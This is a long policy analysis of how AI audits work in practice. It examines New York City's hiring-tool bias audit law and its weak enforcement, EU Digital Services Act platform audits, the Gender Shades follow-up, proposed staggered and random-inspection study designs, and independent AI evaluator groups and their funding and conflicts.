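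The rate of compliance with the duty to publish an audit cannot be calculated because the number of employers using covered tools is unknown. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had published an audit. The rate would be 5 percent if all 267 used covered tools, 28 percent if 50 did, and 100 percent if only those 14 did. Some of the 14 may not have needed an audit. One employer in the study published a report with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not apply to its tool.

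Asking employers did not solve the problem, because only 26 replied and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. The researchers had no legal power to check whether that was true.

### Why the published results look good

The reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The tools may have produced few large disparities, but employers also had a reason to withhold poor results, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. The penalty for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, which may be less than the cost of a discrimination case.

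Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it, and that many tools on the market had ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

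Selective publication can make audit results look much better than they are. Suppose that of 100 audited employers, 60 have good results and 40 have poor ones. If 90 percent of those with good results publish them but only 10 percent of the others do, the public sees 54 good reports and four poor ones. Good results then make up 93 percent of the published reports but only 60 percent of all the audits.

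If auditors sent every report directly to a public repository, employers could not withhold poor results. Wright and colleagues propose a common repository, but employers would publish the reports there themselves and could still leave out poor ones. Outsiders would at least know where to find the reports that are published.

### How the city looked for violations

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. To complain, an applicant would have to know that software had scored them, that the law covered that software, and that the employer had no valid audit. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the department's then commissioner, Mayuga (2025), told the city council in June 2025 that her agency had not received a significant number of complaints. She said the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for this law when it passed, and put education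 first.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public services line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

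The small number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. If real callers fared as badly as the testers, only one in four would have reached the department, and many applicants would never have known they had grounds to call.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public disclosure of the results. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

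This comparison shows that the department's review was unreliable, but neither result can be used to estimate the share of employers that break the law. The 17 problems were only potential violations, and one company may account for several of them. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits, so the review left out employers that used a covered tool but published no audit.

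### The city's reply and the changes in 2026

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, more technical help, and demonstrations of hiring tools during investigations.

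According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells audits under this law, the department declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals undermine its claim about widespread non-compliance, because a department that does not look for violations is unlikely to find evidence of them.

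Accounts differ on whether the department can act proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no authority to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the department was allowed to enforce the law proactively but rarely did. Either way, the department needs no special power to read employers' websites and check the dates of their audits.

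WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026, and that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded its budget and staff. The department also has a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

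More staff and a new strategy do not show that more employers comply. The department could provide evidence by publishing the number of employers it inspects under Local Law 144, the violations it confirms and the penalties it imposes.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect municipal employees, including in hiring. It doesn't change what private employers have to do.

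### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids uncertainty over which companies need an audit, because the European Commission publicly designates the very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

The auditor gives an opinion on each obligation. "Positive" means reasonable assurance that the company complied. "Positive with comments" means the same, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not affect the conclusion. Any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable, according to the text of Article 37 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

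Nineteen companies published their first reports at the end of 2024. Two summaries of the results seem to contradict each other. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) found that 72 percent of opinions were positive, 17 percent were positive with comments and 11 percent were negative. *From regulation to reality*, in the trade magazine Compact, reports that 18 of the 19 platforms received an adverse or qualified result.

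Both can be true if KPMG counted opinions on individual obligations while the magazine counted overall results. A company can comply with most of its obligations and still fail overall because of one. If each of 20 obligations had an independent 11 percent chance of a negative opinion, the chance of at least one negative opinion would be 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90 percent.

In the second year, KPMG counted 79 percent positive opinions and 6 percent negative ones. This could reflect better compliance, easier benchmarks or more lenient auditors. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some reports disclosed benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. A company that promises to answer complaints within 30 days can then pass more easily than one that promises to answer within five.

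The obligations that matter most to the public are probably those in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to minors. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found mostly positive opinions on these articles in the first round of audits, with negative ones only for X (formerly Twitter). Auditors declined to give an opinion in four cases where the Commission was already investigating the company.

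The auditors mainly checked whether platforms had a documented process, a listed remedy for each risk, and the right paperwork. A platform could meet those criteria by recording that its recommendations may promote self-harm videos and listing a filter as the remedy, even if the filter misses most of them. To judge the filter, an auditor would have to measure how many self-harm videos reach teenagers with and without it.

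Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined selected audit reports on profiling minors, explaining recommendations, and using sensitive data for advertising. They observe that little is known about how well the audits ensure compliance.

Companies publish a reply to their auditor's recommendations, so outsiders can follow each one from year to year and the next audit can check whether the company did what it said it would. X responded item by item to the recommendations from its 2025 audit by the accounting firm BDO. For its duty to tell users about out-of-court dispute settlement, X wrote that BDO had recommended no measures because the company already had a process.

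The Commission can impose fines, which makes the European system potentially stronger than New York's. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its misleading blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. But it had opened that case in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports, so the audits cannot have prompted it. The four missing opinions suggest that investigations also limited what auditors were willing to conclude.

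### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Public audits may change systems even when no law requires the audits. The best-known evidence comes from *Gender Shades* (2018). Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software made most of its mistakes on women with darker skin, and the researchers published the results for IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese product Face++ by name.

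In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the three products on the same photographs. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company or product | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
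| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named products improved, and each did better than the two products that the first audit had left out. The photographs included 271 darker-skinned women, so changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The companies updated their software after learning the results, which is consistent with the audit having prompted the improvements.

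*Can AI be Auditable?* presents the episode as a case in which outside scrutiny led to fairer systems. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot prove it, mainly because nobody measured Amazon and Kairos on these photographs at the time of the first audit. If Amazon's error rate had been 50 percent then, it would have fallen by 19 points without any publicity, about as much as Microsoft's. If it had been 31 percent, Amazon would not have improved, and the case that publicity led to fairer systems would be much stronger.

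The researchers had not chosen the three named companies at random either, so those companies may have had more money or better data than the other two, or updates already under way. Five companies are too few for such differences to average out.

The named companies also knew which kind of test they had failed, so they could improve on that test without improving elsewhere. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly audited both companies. The paper suggests that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors publicise.

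The same result adds some evidence that publicity works. The first audit did not include Amazon, but after the follow-up named it, Amazon also released an updated product. Companies had now improved after being named on two separate occasions, which makes a coincidence less likely. It is still unclear how much Amazon would have improved anyway.

A company's own account can strengthen the evidence that an audit changed a system. Twitter used software to decide which part of a picture to show in a preview. Outside researchers and Twitter's own team both found that it favoured White faces. Twitter acknowledged the problem and stopped using the software for most previews. Because Twitter connected the change to the finding, this case depends less on comparing error rates, but it does not separate the effect of the outside criticism from that of the internal test.

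### What staggered start dates could show

To measure an audit law's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. A government can help by requiring audits from different employers at different start dates and collecting the same data from all of them throughout.

Suppose a city has 200 employers that use covered hiring tools. The city randomly chooses 100 of them to begin audits in January 2028, and the others begin a year later. Before the law starts, and again at the end of 2028, every employer confidentially reports how many people it selected from each group. With invented results, the comparison could look like this.

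| Average gap in selection rates | Before | End of 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers that start in 2028 | 10 points | 6 points | −4 |
| Employers that start in 2029 | 10 points | 9 points | −1 |

The gap fell by 4 points in the first group and by 1 point among employers with no audit duty yet, so the law's estimated effect is a fall of 3 points. A before-and-after study of the first group alone would have put the effect at 4 points. If the standard deviation of the changes between employers is 8 points, the standard error is 8 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or 1.13, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 points.

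Governments usually set start dates by an organization's size or sector instead of at random. Researchers can still compare the groups, but they must assume that the gaps would have changed by the same amount in each group without the law. Several years of data from before the law would help them test this. If the gap at large employers was already falling faster than at small ones, a law that started with large employers would look more effective than it was.

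Three problems could remain even with random dates:

- **Early preparation.** Employers in the second group may fix their tools before their own deadline, which would make the effect look smaller.
- **Shared software.** A supplier that corrects its tool for one employer may send the update to all its customers. The city could avoid this by giving all customers of the same supplier the same start date.
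- **Abandoned tools.** Some employers may stop using the software, as one told Wright and colleagues it had done for jobs in New York. The study should keep counting their applicants, because human recruiters may treat them better or worse than the software did.

The last problem is a reason to measure the employer's decisions as well as the tool's. A law could eliminate biased software and leave applicants no better off if biased managers made the decisions instead.

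Existing laws offer only a rough comparison. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, describe an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 and a Connecticut law whose rules on hiring tools start in October 2027. Both require notices about AI but not bias audits, and Illinois also explicitly prohibits uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect. A difference in outcomes between the two states could come from the prohibition, the notices, or the local job market.

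### What random inspections could show

A city where an audit requirement is already in force everywhere can still choose employers at random for inspection. This would also resolve null compliance, where outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no public audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. New York could randomly select 200 employers that have job openings in the city but no audit that outsiders can find, and then use its legal powers to find out what software each one uses.

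Suppose a random sample of 200 employers includes 140 that do not use a covered tool, 15 that have published an audit in an obscure place, and 45 that have broken the law. The estimated share of violators is 22.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 17 to 28 percent. That would mean roughly 1,700 to 2,800 violators in a city with 10,000 such employers. The Comptroller's review of 32 companies could not support such an estimate because all of them had already published an audit.

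Complaints can still direct inspectors to serious cases, but the city should count those inspections separately. If it investigated only employers named in complaints, it would probably find a higher rate of violations than is typical. If few people complained, it might find almost no violations.

Random inspections can also show whether being inspected changes hiring outcomes. A year later, the city could compare outcomes at the inspected employers with those at the uninspected employers on the same list. It would have to measure both groups in the same way, for example with paired tests. It could not use the employers' own audits, because many of the uninspected employers would have none.

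This comparison would measure the effect of being inspected, but not the effect of knowing an inspection is possible. Employers that were not selected might still improve their tools because they could be inspected later. To measure this deterrent effect, the city could inspect 5 percent of employers in some randomly chosen industries and 30 percent in others, and compare the uninspected employers in the two groups. No experiment comparable to the one in Gujarat has tested whether an audit law reduces discrimination by hiring software.

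## How independent research groups develop and spread methods

New York City made its bias audit compulsory before anyone had tested whether the audit reduces discrimination. Independent research groups can test a method earlier, while it is still easy to change. They have no legal power to enter an organisation, so they need partners to give them access to systems. They also need donors to pay for the work.

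### From a decision to a method that others can use

| Stage | Access | Skills | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a decision to inform | The person who will make it | Law, policy | Short, unless the decision moves |
| Find a site and affected people | A willing organisation, community groups | Negotiation, community work | Often months |
| Build a prototype | Staff, existing forms, future users | Interviewing, design, knowledge of the system | About 11 months for the NHS assessment below |
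| Pilot it | A live project and its records | Running workshops, analysis | 18 months for the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's series of pilots |
| Publish the results | Permission to report failures | Clear writing | Weeks, if the partner has already agreed |
| Have others repeat it | A second team with the same evidence | Statistics | About 280 hours of assessors' time for the template trial described earlier |
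| Maintain it | Reports from users | Editing, legal updates | As long as anyone uses it |

An assessment can usefully start with a decision that someone has to make by a deadline, such as whether a city will buy a fraud-scoring system in June. If it starts with "Is this system ethical?", there may be nobody to act on the answer, because that question isn't tied to a decision-maker or a deadline.

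The organisation has to show researchers more than a sales demonstration, and the people affected by the system need a reason to give up their free time. A prototype of the method can be a few pages of questions. Researchers can try it first on a finished project, where bad questions do no harm. Before a live pilot, they should record the organisation's existing plans so that they can see what changes.

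A research group's first agreement with a partner should include the right to publish, because a partner that has just seen a bad result has little reason to grant it. If groups publish only their successes, other people will repeat their failures.

Someone else then has to use the method without the designers present, relying on the wording of each question rather than on knowledge of what it was supposed to mean. The assurance framework by Kim and colleagues has yet to pass this test.

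Published methods need updating, and that work is easy to leave out of a budget. For example, ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to rights assessments in 2025, and in July 2026 the European Union changed the article it explains.

### The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab

The research institute Data & Society launched the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab in May 2023 to develop impact assessments with the people a system may affect. The lab worked with government bodies, non-profits and companies. Its project page, *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, lists seven pilot projects. In one, community members tested a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence by trying to make it fail. In another, community organisations helped assess a city's trial of software that detects objects in images. Others examined wellness chatbots, data centres and the effects of algorithms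 on wages.

Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* describes serious logistical problems. One product changed dramatically 20 minutes before the first workshop, and the researchers had to rearrange the session. Some of the staff they worked with lost their jobs, and others were rushing because their contracts were about to end. Almost every pilot took far longer than the team expected. The researchers also drew up a template for judging possible partners, which made them discuss who held the power to decide and whether a project was too risky to join.

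The people the lab consulted did not always want the role they were offered. In one city, residents asked for workshops on how AI is used, not just a chance to evaluate a system for the city. Communities sometimes asked why an organisation was using AI at all. Some partners told the lab that having outsiders present allowed them to slow a project down, refuse it or argue for abolishing it. The evidence for this effect on decisions comes from the partners' own accounts, and the lab often had no final say in what happened.

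After 18 months of pilots, Data & Society turned the work into a guide, mainly for city employees who are considering an AI system or already testing one. It is designed for organisations without large technical teams. The city holds two 90-minute sessions with staff and residents for each community organisation that takes part. The city also needs interpreters, an accessible room, gift cards for participants, a fee for the organisation, childcare and someone to answer questions afterwards. A city working with five organisations would spend 15 hours in sessions, and probably much more time finding people and preparing.

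Data & Society's guide recommends starting while the city is still defining the problem. It also covers later stages, including a public relations emergency. Using the guide in an emergency needs care, because a city can calm people by listening to them without changing the system.

The method uses conversations to collect questions, concerns and alternatives. It does not measure how large a system's effects are. The researchers believe that these conversations bring out essential insights, but they had no comparison group, so they can't say how many of the same problems a careful official would have found alone.

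The lab refuses to certify any system as safe because nobody can know all of a system's possible consequences. This is reasonable, since two sessions can reveal a hazard but can't rule out others. The refusal also leaves partners without a certificate to use in their advertising. They can still advertise that they consulted the community, and Data & Society asks whether its presence might end up rubber-stamping harmful systems.

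### The NHS assessment

The Ada Lovelace Institute's work was meant to inform a more specific decision, namely who could use a database of medical scans. The NHS AI Lab, part of England's health service, was planning the database, called the National Medical Imaging Platform, for researchers and companies.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *MoU for algorithmic impact assessment project* (March 2021) is the agreement between the two bodies. Under it, the institute would interview the platform's planners and possible users, design the assessment, and check with a range of stakeholders that it was feasible. The agreement also committed the institute from the start to publishing a report with steps the NHS could act on.

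The report, *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare*, followed in February 2022 and proposed seven stages. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) adds two steps to the patient workshop and committee decision described earlier: the assessment is published, and the applicants keep it up to date.

The design had an advantage over the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab because applicants wanted the scans and could get them only through a committee that could turn them down. A public body could therefore require an assessment from private companies without a new law. The arrangement also made the method dependent on a database that did not yet exist.

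The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022) lists seven problems its researchers had not solved, including who should pay for public participation, how often to repeat an assessment, and how to judge its quality. They had considered using an independent assessor to judge quality, but only as a short-term answer. They also doubted that a single form could serve every sector, and wanted extensive trials before governments wrote such assessments into law.

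The NHS AI Lab agreed to run a trial. It was to cover requests for data from the planned platform and from an existing collection of Covid patients' chest images, according to Computer Weekly's *NHS England works with Ada Lovelace Institute to tackle AI bias*.

Neither body appears to have published results from the trial, so outsiders cannot tell whether it finished, whether applicants found the process useful, or whether the process changed any product. NHS Transformation Directorate's *Governing the use of data for AI* still described the assessment as "being trialled" in a copy stored in July 2026, more than four years after the announcement, though the page may be out of date. Usher Institute's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* reports a favourable independent evaluation of the Lab as a whole, but that does not show whether the assessment worked.

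Even a short account of a failed trial would be valuable. It could report how many applicants started the assessment, how many finished, how long they took and what they changed. Without it, another health service that likes the design would have to find these things out for itself.

### Three groups that study general-purpose models

Three newer groups concentrate on general-purpose models and on the people who test them.

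| | AVERI | AI Evaluator Forum | EvalEval Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Think tank | Network of 12 organisations | Research coalition |
| Main work by late 2026 | Auditing framework, BenchRisk | AEF-1 standard, open letter on embedded evaluators | Study of 434 reports and other sources, public dataset |
| Money | $7.5 million by January 2026, from named donors | Charities fund many of its members | Not covered by the study's conflict statement |
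| Declared ties | Donors include AI company staff and an AI insurer | AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose conflicts in each evaluation | Some authors worked on models or evaluations in the study |

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025. The institute published its auditing framework, including the AI Assurance Levels, in January 2026. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes BenchRisk, a tool for grading the quality of AI tests. An auditor could use it on a company's private tests and publish a verdict without revealing the questions.

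AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not want to become an auditing firm. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that it was trying to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years. That is about $460,000 per person per year, including all running costs, which gives an idea of how much funding this kind of research needs.

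No single donor provides most of AVERI's money. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and writes standards that auditors could check, so it stands to gain if audits spread. Current and former employees of leading AI companies have also donated, though no executives have. Five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered AVERI free use of their models. Staff of two donors, the AI Underwriting Company and Fathom, are on the framework's author list.

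The evaluation group Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. On 4 December 2025, the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations that covers independence, access and transparency. AVERI staff helped write it, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff did too. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding standard for audits.

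The EvalEval Coalition studies AI evaluations. Its main result is Reuel and colleagues' study of social impact reporting. The team released its scores so that others can check them. Some members had helped build the models or write the evaluations they were scoring. They disclosed this and applied the same procedure to every source. These steps guard against favouritism in choosing sources better than favouritism in scoring them, but outsiders can look for biased scoring in the published data.

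### Conflicts a checklist can miss

AEF-1 includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the company being evaluated or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the question doesn't cover past or future jobs. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

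Bak-Coleman cites a member of METR's team who was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company. METR could still truthfully answer "no" to the question about employment. Bak-Coleman knew of the conflict from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what that question asked. He also cites a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

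AEF-1 rules out control of the assessor by the company under evaluation, but does not expressly rule out control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public record does not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

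AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose relevant conflicts, and a careful evaluator would take this to include a job offer. A specific question with a time limit would work better because it doesn't depend on the evaluator recognizing the offer as a conflict.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects more broadly that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support the evaluators, and staff move between all three. He argues that the public would not accept this in the oil or tobacco industry. These ties make it more important that somebody outside the same circle of donors repeats the work, though they do not show that any particular finding is wrong.

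### Dependence on companies for access

An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still need its cooperation. METR, for example, accepts no payment for its assessments of AI companies but does accept access to their models and free use of them, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

Access may affect what an evaluator writes. In its report on four companies in early 2026, METR tried not to invite comparisons of their safety or capabilities. A company that expects to rank last has good reason not to take part, so this may have helped keep all four involved. But a customer choosing between two models would want that comparison. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose in future.

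The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, sets out terms that would reduce this dependence. Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, and could speak directly to a company's board. They would do no other significant business with the company, and their funding would continue after an unwelcome finding.

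The source of such funding is uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

### Legal protection for good-faith research

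Researchers who test a system without the company's permission also risk losing their accounts or being sued. Common tools for testing from outside, such as false accounts and automated questions, may violate the provider's terms of use. Even a weak lawsuit is expensive for a small group to defend against.

Brundage and colleagues want governments and AI developers to create safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. These are rules that protect people from legal action if they meet stated conditions. The protection would apply only to auditors who follow established good practice, and victims of a harmful system should still have someone to hold liable. Participants at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also raised the need for legal protection.

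A company's promise is quicker to obtain than a law, but the company can withdraw it. If lawmakers defined the good-practice condition by a standard that a few established evaluators wrote, a journalist or claimants' group using a different but sound method might have no protection. A definition based on conduct, such as avoiding harm to users and reporting dangerous flaws privately first, would cover more people.

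### Routes to adoption

The simplest way for a research group to spread a method is to let others use it for free. The licence for Data & Society's guide lets anyone copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes, provided they share their version on the same terms. A city can use the guide, but a consulting firm would need permission to sell it. Data & Society asks users to report back through an online form, and their responses could eventually show who uses the guide and what they change.

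Training is a less developed way of spreading methods. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) examines whether AI assurance should become a profession and finds the field fragmented and largely ad hoc. Brundage and colleagues have proposed an accreditation programme with several grades of certificate, but it has not yet been set up.

Standards bodies can spread a method between countries. In April 2026, a working group of IEEE, an international engineering association, approved its own first draft of a standard for scoring how trustworthy an AI system is, including its fairness, safety and privacy. This approval is an early step in the standards process. Governments also issue joint guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on behalf of ten members, including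 the United States, Kenya and the European Union.

Buyers can require a method before they sign a contract. Data & Society has published a procurement handbook for public bodies that want to limit the environmental harm from AI. Brundage told Kahn that large business customers, insurers and investors might demand audits, and AVERI wants governments to demand them when they buy AI for health or defence.

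A method built into an official form reaches everyone who has to complete the form. The NHS assessment is the clearest case of a public body adopting a research group's design, but it also shows that an announced assessment may not be in routine use.

Legislation and official rules have the widest reach, though a mistake in a law is harder to correct than one in a free guide. Kahn reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers of models with systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access. The European Commission's AI Office has since held a workshop on who should qualify as an evaluator and summarised it in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory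 AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

### Why adoption is not evidence of validity

A method's popularity may not reflect its accuracy, because organisations also choose methods that are quick, free, familiar or compulsory. Suppose one template takes an hour and finds four of ten known hazards, while another takes a day and finds seven. If 80 of 100 agencies choose the first because it is quicker, the template that misses more hazards would rank first by number of users.

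The AI Evaluator Forum cites early use of AEF-1 by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Transluce founded the forum and METR's staff helped write the standard, so those two groups' use of it shows commitment but is not an outside judgement that it works. Stronger evidence would come from an evaluator that had no part in AEF-1 comparing it with another conflict-of-interest policy and finding that AEF-1 caught more undisclosed ties.

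In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Miranda Bogen and colleagues say that New York City's compulsory audits seem to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. They warn that a badly designed system of assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

Adoption does show that people can fit a method into their work. If users keep comparable records as the method spreads, those records can also provide the data for a staggered comparison like the one described earlier.

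### Studying a method and campaigning for it

Research groups that also campaign for a method may get their reports read more widely, but they have a reason to overlook the method's faults. AVERI both studies outside audits of leading AI companies and campaigns for them to become "effective and universal". Brundage calls such audits a "no-brainer". He also warns against a flood of cheap, low-quality audits, but a finding that even good audits change very little would undercut AVERI's campaign.

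The September letter, which called on all leading AI companies to embed independent evaluators, raises a similar difficulty. Its signatories included the head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, both signing in a personal capacity. Two months later, OpenAI named both organisations as embedded assessors. Their experience makes their views on access worth hearing, but they are not neutral on whether companies should have embedded evaluators.

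The Ada Lovelace Institute handled this tension well in 2022 by promoting impact assessments as a useful tool while telling lawmakers that the assessments were not ready to become a legal requirement. Data & Society describes its lab as committed to both experimenting and standardising. Those aims can also conflict, because a standard has to stay fixed long enough for people to use it.

A group can protect its research by stating in advance which result would make it stop recommending a method. It can then give the decisive test to people with no stake in the outcome and agree that they will publish whatever they find.
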